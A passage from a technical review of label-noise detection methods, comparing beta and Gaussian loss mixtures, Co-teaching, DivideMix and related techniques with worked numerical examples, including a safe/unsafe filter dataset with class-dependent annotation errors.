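Arazo and colleagues wanted an accurate classifier, so they use the posterior to correct the training labels. For an example with noise posterior w, the network trains towards a blend:

target = (1 − w) × observed label + w × predicted class

If a picture of a cat has the label "dog" and a noise posterior of 0.76, and the network predicts "cat", the target is 76% "cat" and 24% "dog". An earlier method used the same blend with w fixed at 0.2 for every example, which makes it a good test of whether the posterior adds anything. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10 at the end of training, with 80% noise:

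| | w fixed at 0.2 | w from the beta mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Without mixup | 25.7% | 64.2% |
| With mixup | 74.6% | 86.6% |

The correction also helps later fits by discouraging the network from memorising wrong labels. Their losses stay high, so the mixture can separate them more easily after the next epoch. In these runs, the ROC-AUC for telling clean labels from wrong ones rose during training and passed 0.98 at 20%, 50% and 80% noise. A single fit after an ordinary warm-up does not benefit from the correction, so it may do worse.

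The same loop can preserve mistakes. If a correct label gets a high noise posterior, the network trains towards its own wrong prediction, so the loss against the correct label stays high, and so does the posterior. With 90% noise on CIFAR-10, the network's predictions were too poor to serve as targets, and the main method ended at 9.9% accuracy, no better than guessing. A variant that first used the network's class probabilities as targets, then gradually switched to its single predicted class, reached 68.7%.

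### Beta or Gaussian components

Many methods, including DivideMix, use Gaussian components instead. Lu and He (2024), in *Mitigating Noisy Supervision Using Synthetic Samples with Soft Labels*, fitted two Gaussians to CIFAR-10 losses after 10 epochs of training and could still distinguish the two groups at 80% noise.

A Gaussian is a poor match for clean losses, which pile up near zero and have a long tail to the right. The Beta(1, 9) distribution from the example has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.09. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation puts about 13% of its probability below zero, where no loss can be, and too little in the right-hand tail. Replacing both betas in the example with Gaussians that have the same means and variances changes the posteriors:

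| Normalised loss | Beta components | Gaussian components |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.97 |

If the beta mixture is correct, about a quarter of the examples with a loss of 0.4 are clean, but the Gaussian mixture gives each of them a probability close to 1 of being mislabelled.

Gaussians with unequal variances can also produce a posterior that rises and then falls. The logarithm of the odds that a label is wrong is

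ln[λ_w σ_c / (λ_c σ_w)] + (ℓ − μ_c)² / (2σ_c²) − (ℓ − μ_w)² / (2σ_w²)

Here c and w stand for the clean and wrong components, μ is a mean and σ a standard deviation. When the two variances are equal, the ℓ² terms cancel and the odds rise steadily with the loss. Otherwise the expression is quadratic in ℓ, and the wider component is more probable at both extremes. Suppose that in a heavily mislabelled dataset the wrong component has weight 0.8, mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, and the clean one has weight 0.2, mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.2. The noise posterior peaks at 0.97 for a loss of 0.6 and falls to 0.55 at 0.9. At 1.0, the highest loss in the dataset, it is only 0.08, so the example would be classed as probably clean.

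If the component for wrong labels is the wider one, the smallest losses get a raised noise posterior instead. Beta mixtures can have a similar problem. Their noise posterior is sure to rise with the loss only if the component for wrong labels has an α at least as large as the clean one's and a β no larger. With Beta(1, 9) for clean losses and Beta(10, 10) for wrong ones, the posterior falls as the loss rises above 0.9. It is worth plotting the posterior against the loss before using it.

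Arazo and colleagues report that betas improved the ROC-AUC by "around 5 points" over Gaussians on CIFAR-10 with 80% noise. Their appendix gives an ROC-AUC of 0.98 with betas and 0.94 with Gaussians, and a final classifier accuracy of 86.6% with betas and 83.5% with Gaussians. ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the examples, and any posterior that rises with the loss ranks them as the loss does. Two such posteriors computed from the same losses would have the same ROC-AUC. The gain must therefore come from a posterior that doesn't always rise with the loss, or from the training loop, since each mixture guided its own run and so produced different losses. It doesn't show that betas would rank examples better after a single warm-up, where their clearer advantage is a more realistic probability.

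Another option is to change the losses so that the Gaussians fit them better. *BadLabel* (2023) describes a penalty on overconfident predictions that stops the losses from clustering at zero, which DivideMix also uses.

### A beta mixture on text

Garg, Ramakrishnan and Thumbe (2021), in *Towards Robustness to Label Noise in Text Classification via Noise Modeling*, applied the beta mixture to two text datasets, TREC (about 5,000 training questions in six classes) and AG-News (112,000 news articles in four classes). They changed 10% to 50% of the labels at random and trained small networks that started from pretrained word vectors. On TREC with 40% noise, the losses of clean and mislabelled examples first separated and later merged, as they do with images.

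After a warm-up of 6, 10 or 20 epochs, they fitted the mixture once and added a small second network on top of the classifier, which learns to predict the observed labels, including the wrong ones. The classifier also trains directly on the observed labels, and the mixture determines how much each example counts in that training. A "soft" version weights each example by the probability that its label is clean, and a "hard" version uses only the examples where that probability exceeds 0.5.

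The method mainly prevented the late decline in accuracy. With 50% noise on TREC, the accuracy of an ordinary LSTM, a network that reads text in sequence, fell from 77.6% at its best epoch to 50.4% at the last, while the hard version had 82.4% at both. On AG-News with the same noise, an ordinary convolutional network peaked slightly higher than the hard version (87.4% against 86.6%) but ended much lower (62.2% against 83.1%). When Garg and colleagues tied the errors in AG-News to the news agencies AP and Reuters, no version improved the best accuracy by more than 0.9 points. They report only the classifiers' accuracy, so the results are indirect evidence of how many wrong labels the mixture found.

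Other work on text has had less success. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) shows a case where the losses of correct and wrong labels overlapped throughout training. *MANTRA* (Zhao, Fard and Wu, 2025) fine-tuned code models with 5% to 15% of the training labels corrupted. Clean and corrupted examples had distinct losses in the smaller models and in the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama. Their losses differed less in StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5-Coder, which are about the same size as CodeLlama.

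### Adding a third component

Some correctly labelled examples are hard, so their losses fall between the two groups. A two-component mixture has to divide them between "clean" and "wrong". A third component could collect them instead, and *Reliable Mislabel Detection for Video Capsule Endoscopy Data* (2026) fits one to average losses for this purpose.

Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg (2026), in *LiNC*, fit three Gaussians to a different quantity. They give every training example a trust value, which starts at 1 and changes during training. It sets how much the network trains towards the observed label and how much towards its own prediction. Gradient descent changes the trust value according to

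loss of the observed label − entropy of the prediction

Trust falls when the loss is greater than the entropy of the model's prediction and rises when it is smaller. Suppose a three-class model is shown a picture of a cat and assigns a probability of 0.9 to "cat" and 0.05 to each of the other two classes. The entropy is 0.39. If the label is "dog", the loss is 3.00 and trust falls quickly. If the label is "cat", the loss is 0.11 and trust rises.

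The middle group plausibly contains examples with two defensible labels. If the model gives each label a probability of 0.5, the loss and the entropy are both 0.69, so their difference is zero. Only a small built-in decay then changes the trust value, which would fall from 1 to about 0.59 over the five warm-up epochs.

After the warm-up, Moturu and colleagues fit the three Gaussians and call the groups noisy, ambiguous and clean, from least to most trusted. They correct only the noisy group. On OrganSMNIST, a medical scan dataset, with 20% symmetric noise, the trust values detected wrong labels with an AUC of 0.984, compared with 0.913 for the best other method tested and 0.865 for AUM. Across ten medical datasets with 50% noise, average accuracy at the end of training rose from 58.8% to 80.2%.

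These results support the trust values more than the third component. The only support for using three components rather than two is a remark that two "over-corrected" borderline cases in preliminary experiments, and the paper gives no figures for that comparison. The label errors were random replacements, with no record of which images experts would disagree about, so the experiments couldn't show whether the middle group contained those images. Moturu and colleagues acknowledge that a fit with three components returns three groups even when no labels are wrong. They suspect this problem in the one case out of 50 where their method was less accurate than ordinary training, which was on the PathMNIST dataset with 10% noise (91.5% against 95.4%). They also warn that a trust value isn't the probability that a label is correct.

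Instead of fixing the number of components, Zhao and colleagues choose it with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), and take the number that gives the lowest value of

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n

L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted mixture, k the number of parameters and n the number of examples. A third Gaussian adds three parameters (a mean, a variance and a weight). With 50,000 examples, BIC favours adding it if it raises ln L by more than 16, which is only about 0.0003 per example. Fitting a single skewed cluster of clean losses can easily take two or three Gaussians, so the number BIC selects may not match the number of kinds of label in the data.

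### When the components do not mean "clean" and "wrong"

EM always returns the number of components it was given, even if the histogram has only one hump. Two Gaussian curves with equal weights and widths merge into one hump when their means are less than two standard deviations apart. At exactly two, they share about 32% of their area. Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, measured much larger overlaps on photographs of skin lesions. They kept a pretrained image model fixed and trained a small classifier on its outputs, a common approach that takes little compute. The clean and mislabelled losses overlapped by 53% with 20% symmetric noise, and by 61% with 40% noise, whether symmetric or class-dependent.

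Li and Wang conclude that the losses cannot reliably separate clean from wrong labels here, but ranking examples by loss was still informative. With 40% symmetric noise, the 39% of examples with the lowest losses were 95% clean, compared with 60% for the whole dataset. A mixture model is hard to apply because a single hump has no visible boundary, so the split depends heavily on the assumed shape of the components. *BadLabel* suggests that if a Bayesian version of the Gaussian mixture converges slowly on the losses, clean and wrong labels are probably not separable.

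Class-dependent errors bring the two groups closer together, because the network learns to predict the common mistakes. *Robust Learning by Self-Transition for Handling Noisy Labels* tested a version of the beta-mixture method on CIFAR-100 with 40% noise and reported a test error of 32.2% for symmetric noise and 46.3% for class-dependent noise. Arazo and colleagues also found their mixture less useful on Clothing1M, where sellers often confuse similar garments in their descriptions.

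A mixture model is hard to fit when a dataset has very few errors, even if the two distributions are well separated. Suppose 1% of 10,000 labels are wrong and the losses follow the same two beta distributions as before. Above a loss of 0.4 there are about 71 wrong labels and 100 clean ones, so EM must estimate the component for wrong labels from a region where most examples are clean. With no errors at all, any second component can only describe clean examples. On CIFAR-100 without added noise, the main method of Arazo and colleagues reached 70.3% accuracy, while ordinary training reached 76.1%. Other parts of the method may account for some of the gap. Arazo and colleagues suggest that mistaken posteriors contribute, because the network then trains on its own predictions instead of correct labels.

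A single outlier can also spoil a beta fit, because the method divides every loss by the largest one. Suppose the highest loss is 5, a typical clean loss is 0.3 and a typical wrong one is 3. Dividing by 5 turns the typical losses into 0.06 and 0.6. If one more example has a loss of 20, meaning the model gave its label a probability of about two in a billion, they become 0.015 and 0.15. All the other losses now fall in the bottom quarter of the range, and the betas need different shapes to fit them. Capping the losses at a high percentile before dividing would limit the damage. Gaussians don't have this problem, because multiplying every loss by a constant rescales their means and standard deviations without changing the posteriors.

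The hardest failure to notice occurs when the mixture model fits the losses well but separates easy examples from hard ones rather than correct labels from wrong ones. If a dataset has no label errors, but 80% of its examples are easy with Beta(1, 9) losses and 20% are hard with Beta(4, 4) losses, its losses have the same distribution as those in the worked example. EM returns the same components, the same estimated noise rate of 20% and the same posterior of 0.76 at a loss of 0.4, although every label is right. More data or a better fitting procedure would not distinguish the two datasets, so someone has to check a sample of the labels by hand. Of the examples with a loss of 0.4, about three quarters would be mislabelled in the worked example and none in this dataset.

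## Selecting small-loss examples during training

Small-loss selection trains the network only on examples with low losses, on the assumption that their labels are correct. It repeats this selection in every batch or epoch.

### The basic rule

A network trains on one batch of examples at a time, often 128. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, compute the loss of every example in the batch, keep the fraction R with the lowest losses and update the weights using only those. The fraction shrinks during the first ten epochs:

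R = 1 − τ × min(T/10, 1)

Here T is the number of epochs completed and τ is the assumed noise rate. If τ is 45%, the network trains on all 128 examples at first, on about 99 after five epochs and on about 70 from the tenth epoch onwards.

The schedule works as a warm-up that ends gradually, so the network stops training on most of the wrong labels before it memorises them. Its length mattered little on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where replacing 10 with 5 or 15 in the formula changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

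The same rule can run on the whole dataset. In *Step-E* (2025), each epoch begins with a "probe pass", which computes the loss of every training example without changing the weights. The method then sorts the examples by loss and trains only on a fraction with the lowest losses.

### Self-confirmation

Selection and training both lower the total loss of the examples kept. Selection keeps the examples with the lowest loss under the current network, and training on them reduces the total further. This total doesn't depend on the true labels, so it can become very small even if many of the selected examples are mislabelled.

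Suppose the cut-off is a loss of 1.5. A cat labelled "dog" looks slightly like a dog, and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.3. The loss is 1.20, so the network trains on the example. This raises the probability of "dog" and puts the loss further below the cut-off in the next epoch. The network gives "cat" a probability of only 0.2 for an unusual cat with the correct label. The loss is 1.61, so the network skips the example, and its loss can then fall only if training on other pictures happens to raise the probability of "cat" for this one.

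A network that picks its own training data tends to reinforce its early mistakes, both the wrong labels it accepted and the correct ones it rejected.

### Co-teaching: two networks select for each other

Han and colleagues try to weaken this feedback by training two networks, A and B, with the same architecture but different random starting weights. For each batch:

1. Both networks compute the loss of every example.
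2. Each network selects the fraction R with the lowest losses.
3. A trains on the examples that B selected, and B trains on those that A selected.

At the end of each epoch, R shrinks according to the schedule.

If A mistakenly gives the mislabelled cat a low loss, the mistake affects B's training first and affects A's only if B also comes to give the picture a low loss. Han and colleagues expect the two networks to make different mistakes because they start from different weights, and compare the exchange to students marking each other's exams. The exchange lengthens the feedback loop but doesn't remove it, and it helps less if both networks make the same mistake.

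The experiments used symmetric noise and "pair-flip" noise, in which every class has a single possible wrong label. With 45% pair-flip noise, 55% of the pictures in a class have the right label and 45% share the same wrong one. With 50% symmetric noise and ten classes, each wrong label accounts for less than 6%. All these percentages are shares of labels that are actually wrong. The table gives average accuracy on CIFAR-10 over the last ten of 200 epochs:

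| Noise | Ordinary training | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 20% | 76.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| Symmetric, 50% | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| Pair-flip, 45% | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |

In MentorNet, an earlier small-loss method, the classifier's selection errors feed back into its own training. Co-teaching's lead over MentorNet was largest with pair-flip noise, but on CIFAR-100 with that noise, Co-teaching reached only 34.8% accuracy, less than three points above ordinary training. With 20% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, a method that estimates the transition matrix and uses it to correct the loss did better than selection, with 84.6% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 6.6% with pair-flip noise.

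Later comparisons are less favourable to Co-teaching. *Regroup Median Loss for Combating Label Noise* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists 72.8% accuracy for Co-teaching on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, close to the original figure. But it lists 75.5% for ordinary training, compared with 48.9% in the original paper. The size of Co-teaching's advantage depends heavily on how the baseline is trained.

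The rerun in *BadLabel* shows one reason, by giving accuracy both at the best epoch and at the end of training. These are its results on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise:

| Noise | Ordinary, best | Ordinary, end | Co-teaching, best | Co-teaching, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 79.9% | 64.8% | 84.8% | 84.7% |
| 60% | 69.8% | 41.4% | 58.3% | 58.0% |
| 80% | 43.0% | 17.2% | 21.8% | 21.1% |

Co-teaching prevented the late decline at every noise level. But at 60% and 80% noise, stopping ordinary training at its best epoch would have given a better classifier. Finding that epoch requires some clean validation data, which Co-teaching doesn't need if the noise rate is known.

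### DivideMix: keeping the pictures without their labels

Co-teaching discards a suspicious example entirely, although usually only the label is at fault. DivideMix, by Li and colleagues, discards the label and keeps the picture. It then uses semi-supervised learning, which trains on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled examples. The procedure is:

1. Train two networks on all the data for a warm-up period, with a penalty on overconfident predictions if the noise is class-dependent.
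2. Compute each network's loss on every training example and fit two Gaussians to each network's losses by expectation-maximisation.
3. Keep the label of every example whose probability of being clean is at least 0.5, and remove the other labels.
4. Give each network the split computed from the other network's losses.
5. Train both networks for one epoch on the labelled and unlabelled examples, then return to step 2.

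Li and colleagues tried beta distributions as well, but found that they tended to come out flat and failed on class-dependent noise.

Step 5 gives every picture a target to train towards. If a picture kept its label, the target blends the label with the network's prediction, as in the method of Arazo and colleagues. In DivideMix, the label's weight w is the probability that the label is clean, and it comes from the other network. If a picture has no label, the target is the average of both networks' predictions over two randomly altered copies of the picture. DivideMix then "sharpens" each target by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1. Finally, it applies mixup to the pictures and their targets.

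Suppose a picture of a cat has the label "dog", and both networks give "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1. If w is 0.4, the method discards the label, and the sharpened target is 99% "cat". If w is 0.6, it blends the label with the networks' prediction, which gives 64% "dog", and sharpening raises this to 76%. A small change in w across the threshold can therefore reverse the target.

When label noise is heavy, the networks can end up assigning every picture to one class. An additional term in the loss prevents this by pushing the average prediction towards equal shares for all classes. That suits CIFAR-10, whose classes are the same size, but assuming equal shares would be questionable for a dataset in which one class is rare.

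#### Results and ablations

On CIFAR-10 with a stated symmetric noise rate of 50%, DivideMix ended training at 94.4% accuracy, compared with 91.9% for the method of Arazo and colleagues and 57.9% for ordinary training. The gains were smaller on Clothing1M, where DivideMix reached 74.8%, compared with 73.5% for the best earlier method and 69.2% for ordinary training.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. These are the best accuracies in per cent:

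| Version | CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 40% class-dependent | CIFAR-100, 90% symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 93.2 | 93.4 | 31.5 |
| Two networks in training, one for predictions | 93.0 | 92.7 | 29.9 |
| One network, using its own splits | 92.6 | 91.9 | 27.7 |
| No blending of the labels that stay | 93.0 | 87.7 | 26.9 |
| One network with standard MixMatch | 89.7 | 86.5 | 25.0 |

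MixMatch is the semi-supervised method that DivideMix builds on.

The full method averages the predictions of two networks, which improves accuracy by itself. The second and third rows both use one network for predictions, so comparing them better shows the effect of training two networks together. The difference is 0.4, 0.8 and 2.2 points, and it ranges from 0.2 to 2.2 across all nine settings tested. Self-confirmation seems to do limited damage here, perhaps because mixup and the blended targets already slow the memorisation of wrong labels. With class-dependent noise, blending the labels that are kept mattered far more than training two networks together.

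Even the simplest version in the table did much better than pure selection. With 80% symmetric noise, it reached 89.7%, while Co-teaching+, a successor to Co-teaching, peaked at 67.4% and mixup alone at 71.6%. Much of DivideMix's advantage therefore probably comes from training on the suspicious pictures without their labels. That may be less true of real data. For Clothing1M and WebVision, a collection of web pictures, Li and colleagues gave the loss on unlabelled pictures zero weight, so those pictures contributed only through mixup.

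A second network does not protect against wrong labels that have lower losses than correct ones. *BadLabel* describes an algorithm that chooses wrong labels so that networks fit them before the correct ones. With 60% of CIFAR-10 labels corrupted in this way, the best accuracy was 39.6% for ordinary training, 28.4% for DivideMix and 14.4% for Co-teaching. Selecting small-loss examples lowered accuracy because it favoured the wrong labels.

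### When the assumed noise rate is wrong

Co-teaching needs a value for τ. Han and colleagues knew the noise rate because they had added the noise themselves, and they suggest estimating it from validation data otherwise. To see what a wrong estimate does, take the worked example from the mixture model, in which 2,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong. Keeping the lowest-loss examples gives these counts:

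| Assumed noise rate | Examples kept | Wrong labels kept | Clean examples discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 1,015 | 15 |
| 20% (correct) | 8,000 | 281 | 281 |
| 30% | 7,000 | 67 | 1,067 |

If the assumed noise rate is too low, wrong labels make up 11% of the data kept for training, compared with 3.5% at the correct rate. If it is too high, only 1% of the kept labels are wrong, but the rule discards 13% of the correctly labelled examples. These are the examples that are hardest for the network, and they may belong mostly to rare classes, as *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) found for Co-teaching on skin lesions.

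The table describes a single selection. During training, self-confirmation can make the effect of the wrong labels larger. Han and colleagues measured the outcome on MNIST by setting τ to different multiples of the true noise rate:

| Noise | Half | Three quarters | Correct | 1.25 times | 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 20% | 94.9% | 96.3% | 97.3% | 98.9% | 99.4% |
| Symmetric, 50% | 75.9% | 82.0% | 91.3% | 98.6% | 79.4% |
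| Pair-flip, 45% | 66.7% | 77.9% | 87.6% | 97.9% | 69.5% |

Accuracy was higher when τ was 1.25 times the true noise rate than when it matched that rate, which makes sense if discarding more examples removes wrong labels whose losses overlap with those of clean ones. With heavy noise, raising τ further hurt accuracy. At 1.5 times a true rate of 50%, the networks train on only a quarter of each batch. MNIST is also easy enough that a network can learn well without many of the clean examples, so the benefit of overestimating the noise rate may not carry over to harder data.

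DivideMix doesn't take the noise rate as an input, because its mixture model determines how many labels to remove, but some of its settings still depend on the noise. Li and colleagues raised the threshold on w from 0.5 to 0.6 for 90% noise. They also used a small validation set to choose the weight of the loss on unlabelled images. For CIFAR-10, this weight ranged from 0 at 20% symmetric noise to 50 at 90%. Someone with an unfamiliar dataset would need some verified labels to choose it.

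*ChronoSelect* (2025) criticises small-loss methods for needing this kind of tuning and for forcing ambiguous examples into one of two groups. Its own method keeps a compact record of how the network's predictions for each example change over training, and sorts examples into three groups without an estimate of the noise rate.

### Selection within a batch or over the whole dataset

Co-teaching discards the same fraction of every batch, but the number of wrong labels varies between batches. If 20% of a dataset is mislabelled, a random batch of 128 contains about 26 wrong labels on average, and about 95% of batches contain between 17 and 34. Discarding 26 examples leaves at least eight wrong labels in a batch that has 34, and removes at least nine correctly labelled examples from a batch that has 17.

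Keeping a fixed fraction of each batch does little damage on average when batches are random and of this size. Even if every wrong label had a higher loss than every clean one, an average of one to two wrong labels per batch would get through, which is less than 2% of the examples kept. Overlapping losses did more harm in the example above, leaving 3.5% wrong. Fixed fractions are riskier when batches are small, or when each batch comes from one source or annotator and noise rates differ between them.

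Selecting examples from the whole dataset avoids the problem but requires an extra pass through the data in every epoch. For DivideMix on CIFAR-10, computing the losses and splitting the data took 17.2 seconds per epoch, compared with 16.0 seconds for preparing the mixed batches and 12.5 seconds for the training updates.

Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency*, try to get the benefit of global selection without the extra pass. Their method, Jo-SNC, replaces the loss with a "clean" score between 0 and 1, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If q is the probability of the observed label, the score works out as

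clean score = ½ × [(1 + q) × log₂(1 + q) − q × log₂ q]

For q = 0.9, 0.5 and 0.05, the scores are 0.95, 0.69 and 0.15. (Jo-SNC softens the labels slightly before the calculation, which changes the numbers.)

Jo-SNC records these scores during each epoch, then averages them for each observed class. A moving average of these class means becomes the threshold for the next epoch. Because the threshold is based on the whole dataset, Jo-SNC selects fewer examples from a batch with many wrong labels than from one with few. An example below the threshold can still count as clean if its ten nearest neighbours all have the same label and their average score is high enough.

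The score always increases with q, so without the softening it ranks examples exactly as the loss does. Reusing a threshold from earlier epochs produces the saving, and that would also work with q itself.

Sun and colleagues compared several thresholds on a version of CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise among the examples of 80 classes and further pictures that belong to none of them. These are the accuracies:

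| Threshold | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 59.9% |
| Gaussian mixture | 60.6% |
| One average for all classes | 60.9% |
| A separate average for each class | 62.7% |

A simple average was as accurate as a mixture model here and required less computation. Using separate thresholds for each class improved results further.

On three sets of web pictures (aircraft, birds and cars) with at least a quarter of the labels wrong, Co-teaching and DivideMix both averaged 80.4% accuracy, and Jo-SNC averaged 87.1%. The tie suggests that global selection doesn't guarantee a better model on real noise. Jo-SNC also trains the network to make consistent predictions for altered copies of a picture and for similar pictures, so its lead isn't due to selection alone. On the dataset with 50% noise, this consistency training raised the best accuracy from 56.8% to 62.9%.

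Sun and colleagues count one pass per example per epoch for Jo-SNC and at least two for global methods. But Jo-SNC processes two altered copies of each picture and needs predictions from a second, averaged copy of the network, so the number of passes isn't a direct measure of training time.

### Getting a list of wrong labels

These methods are designed to train a model, and the examples they reject are a by-product. Whether the rejects can serve as a list of label errors depends partly on how the method sets their number. In Co-teaching, the user sets the share to reject, τ. With τ at 20%, the method rejects a fifth of every batch even if all the labels are correct.

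The best setting for training can also be a poor one for detection. In the example with 2,000 wrong labels, the rejected examples would make these lists:

| Assumed noise rate | Examples on the list | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 98% | 49% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 86% | 86% |
| 30% | 3,000 | 64% | 97% |

On MNIST, Co-teaching worked better when τ, the fraction of examples it rejects, was 1.25 times the true noise rate. At that setting, at least a fifth of the rejected examples are clean, even if every mislabelled example has a higher loss than every clean one.

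Co-teaching's selections also change from epoch to epoch. Each time, an example's loss is compared with those of a different set of 127 others, and the two networks may disagree about whether to keep it. A usable list of suspected mislabels has to combine these decisions, such as by counting how often each network rejected each example in the later epochs.

DivideMix provides more information. After each epoch, it produces two estimates of the probability that each label is clean, one from each network, and a user can sort the examples by the average. For every example whose label it removed, it also produces a joint prediction from the two networks, which can be used as a suggested correction. Li and colleagues show such suggestions for pictures from Clothing1M. On CIFAR-10, the ROC-AUC for separating clean from wrong labels rose during training, even with heavy noise, so later estimates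 should be more useful than those from just after the warm-up.

Selecting small-loss examples during training takes longer than ranking examples once by loss, which only requires warming up one network. DivideMix needed 5.2 hours for 300 epochs on CIFAR-10 with one V100, a data-centre graphics processor from 2017.

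## When errors depend on the class

Most of the examples so far spread the wrong labels evenly over the other classes. Real annotators confuse particular classes, such as labelling cats as dogs or a veiled threat as safe. The network learns the pattern in these errors, which lowers the loss on the wrong labels. If one class is also much rarer than the others, a loss-based detector may flag examples of that class instead of the errors.

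### How class-dependent errors change the loss

Suppose that the features of an example settle its true class, and that errors depend only on that class. Suppose also that the model has learned how often each label occurs among examples of each class but hasn't memorised individual labels. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match those frequencies. For an example of true class i with observed label j, the model's probability for the label is then T_ij, the entry in row i and column j of the transition matrix, and

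loss = −ln T_ij

With 40% symmetric noise over ten classes, each wrong label has a probability of 0.4/9, or 0.044. If the same 40% all fall into one class, that wrong label has a probability of 0.4. All the percentages below are shares of labels that are actually wrong:

| Errors | Loss of a wrong label | Loss of a correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, spread over nine classes | 3.11 | 0.51 |
| 40%, all into one class | 0.92 | 0.51 |
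| 60%, all into one class | 0.51 | 0.92 |

At 40% noise, concentrating the errors in one wrong class leaves the loss of the correct labels unchanged but shrinks the gap between correct and wrong labels from 2.60 to 0.41. Real losses scatter around these values, so the smaller gap makes the two groups overlap far more. When such errors exceed 50%, the wrong labels have the lower loss, because the model has learned the wrong label for the class.

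In 2021, Gui, Wang and Tian plotted the losses of CIFAR-10 images under several kinds of label noise in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*. When all the mislabelled images from a given class had the same wrong label, some of them had lower losses than correctly labelled images once the noise rate reached 50%.

### A worked example: safe and unsafe items

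Take a dataset with 9,000 safe items and 1,000 unsafe ones. The annotators label 30% of the unsafe items "safe" and 1% of the safe items "unsafe":

| | Labelled "safe" | Labelled "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Safe items | 8,910 | 90 |
| Unsafe items | 300 | 700 |

Only 390 labels (3.9%) are wrong. Of these, 300 are unsafe items labelled safe, which are the dangerous errors because a filter trained on them learns to let such material through. The other 90 are safe items labelled unsafe.

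Early in training, a model can lower its loss by predicting each label at its overall frequency, without using the items' content. Here 7.9% of the labels are "unsafe", so the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.079 for every item. All 790 "unsafe" labels then have a loss of 2.54, and all the "safe" labels have a loss of 0.08, including those of the 300 missed unsafe items. A detector that flags high losses will flag all 790 "unsafe" labels, 700 of which are correct, and none of the 300 dangerous errors.

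The usual scores make the detector look weak but useful. About 11% of its flags are real labelling errors, compared with 3.9% for random flags, and its ROC-AUC is 0.58. These scores don't show that every error it finds is a safe example labelled harmful.

Now suppose that the model learns to tell safe content from unsafe content and matches the label frequencies within each class. Call this the noisy optimum. The losses become:

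| Group | Items | Loss when the model predicts only label frequencies | Loss at the noisy optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct "safe" labels | 8,910 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Correct "unsafe" labels | 700 | 2.54 | 0.36 |
| Missed unsafe items | 300 | 0.08 | 1.20 |
| False alarms | 90 | 2.54 | 4.61 |

The ranking is now perfect, because both kinds of error have higher losses than both kinds of correct label. But a reviewer who starts at the top of the list and has time for only 90 items will still see just one kind of error, the false alarms.

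A two-part mixture has a different problem, because it must divide four groups into two. It can cut in three places:

| Cut between losses of | Items flagged | Precision | Recall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.36 | 1,090 | 36% | 100% | Flags every correct "unsafe" label |
| 0.36 and 1.20 | 390 | 100% | 100% | Flags exactly the errors |
| 1.20 and 4.61 | 90 | 100% | 23% | Misses all 300 dangerous errors |

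A two-component mixture may split the losses at the lowest cut, because the 8,910 losses near 0.01 form a tall, narrow peak that one component can fit very closely if the other takes everything else. For example, if the losses within each group have a standard deviation of 0.05, two Gaussians fit much better with the lowest cut than with the correct one. Deleting the flagged items would then leave 8,910 safe items and no unsafe ones.

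### Rarity and unequal error rates

In the example, unsafe items are rare and annotators mislabel them more often. Two variants can separate the effects of these problems. The first keeps the 9,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe items but gives both classes an error rate of 3.9%. The second keeps the error rates of 30% for unsafe items and 1% for safe items but has 5,000 items in each class.

| | Rare class, equal error rates | Equal classes, unequal error rates | Both problems |
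|---|---|---|---|
| **Predicting only label frequencies** | | | |
| Any "unsafe" label | 2.03 | 1.04 | 2.54 |
| Any "safe" label | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| **At the noisy optimum** | | | |
| Correct "safe" label | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Correct "unsafe" label | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Missed unsafe item | 3.24 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| False alarm | 3.24 | 4.61 | 4.61 |

Early in training, when the model mainly reflects label frequencies, the rarity of unsafe items is the main obstacle to finding the missed ones. At the noisy optimum, class sizes no longer affect the losses, and only unequal error rates determine how close the losses of missed unsafe items are to those of correctly labelled items. More training can therefore, in theory, remove the effect of rarity but not that of unequal error rates.

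A rare class takes longer to learn, because 1,000 unsafe items together change the model's weights much less than 9,000 safe ones. A warm-up long enough for the model to learn the rare class may let it memorise wrong labels in the large class.

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* includes an experiment on rare classes. It compares PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes of similar size, with a version in which the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest. Both had 20% instance-dependent label noise. With similar class sizes, Co-teaching beat ordinary training in every class. With unequal sizes, it still had higher overall accuracy at the end of training (87.6% against 82.5%) but did worse than ordinary training on the rare classes. The unequal version also has only about a quarter as many images, so class sizes were not the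 only change, but both methods were trained on the same smaller dataset.

### Evidence from medical images and clothing

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* found a more extreme failure on DermaMNIST, which has 7,008 training images of skin lesions in seven classes of very different sizes. With 20% noise, Co-teaching kept almost all the correctly labelled images of the largest class. In two rare classes, it discarded every correctly labelled image early in training and had zero accuracy. Correct labels in these two classes had higher losses than most of the wrong labels in the dataset.

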